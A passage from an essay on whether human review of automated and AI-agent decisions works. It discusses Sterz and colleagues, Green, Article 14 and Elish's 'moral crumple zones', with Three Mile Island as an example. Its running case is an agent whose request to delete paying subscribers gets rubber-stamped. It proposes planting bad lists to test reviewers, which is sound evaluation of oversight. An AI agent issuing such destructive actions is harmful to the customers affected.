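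Sterz and colleagues reply that critics should not dismiss oversight before anyone knows what makes it effective. They cite cases in which people caught automated errors, including the study of the child welfare hotline, and design methods that improve decisions. This rebuts the blanket claim that oversight fails, but Green's demand for evidence still holds. An agency has even more reason to test its own oversight if oversight works in some settings and fails in others.

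Article 14 partly matches Green's position, because it requires oversight to be effective, not just present. But it does not itself require an experiment to show that reviewers catch mistakes. A provider could supply a manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and argue that it had done enough until a regulator or court decided otherwise.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that after an accident the reviewer, as the nearest human, will take the blame and so protect the technology and its makers. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

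One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Early accounts emphasised their error, although the panel's design had made it likely. An employee who approves a database command that turns out to delete paying subscribers could be blamed in the same way.

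The four conditions offer a reply to Elish. On Sterz and colleagues' account, someone who lacked power, knowledge or self-control was not morally responsible for preventing the harm, whatever their job title. Several people can also share responsibility, which fits Wang and colleagues' view that whoever configured the agent can be partly responsible. An employee who saw that 260 accounts had made recent payments and approved the deletion anyway would still deserve some of the blame.

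But Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their definition as a legal one, and neither courts nor employers have to follow it. An employer worried about lawsuits may want an approval on record even if the employee could see very little. To avoid this, the company should agree in writing, before any accident, who is responsible for the agent's permissions, the design of the request and the reviewer's workload.

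The company should also decide what test results would end the arrangement. The office might plant bad lists over three months, first under present conditions and then with a lighter workload and a screen that shows recent payments. If employees still approve most of the bad lists, their approval is not working as a safeguard. The company could then let them spend the time on customers' appeals instead, and keep the agent only if the archive and automatic checks are enough without employee approval.
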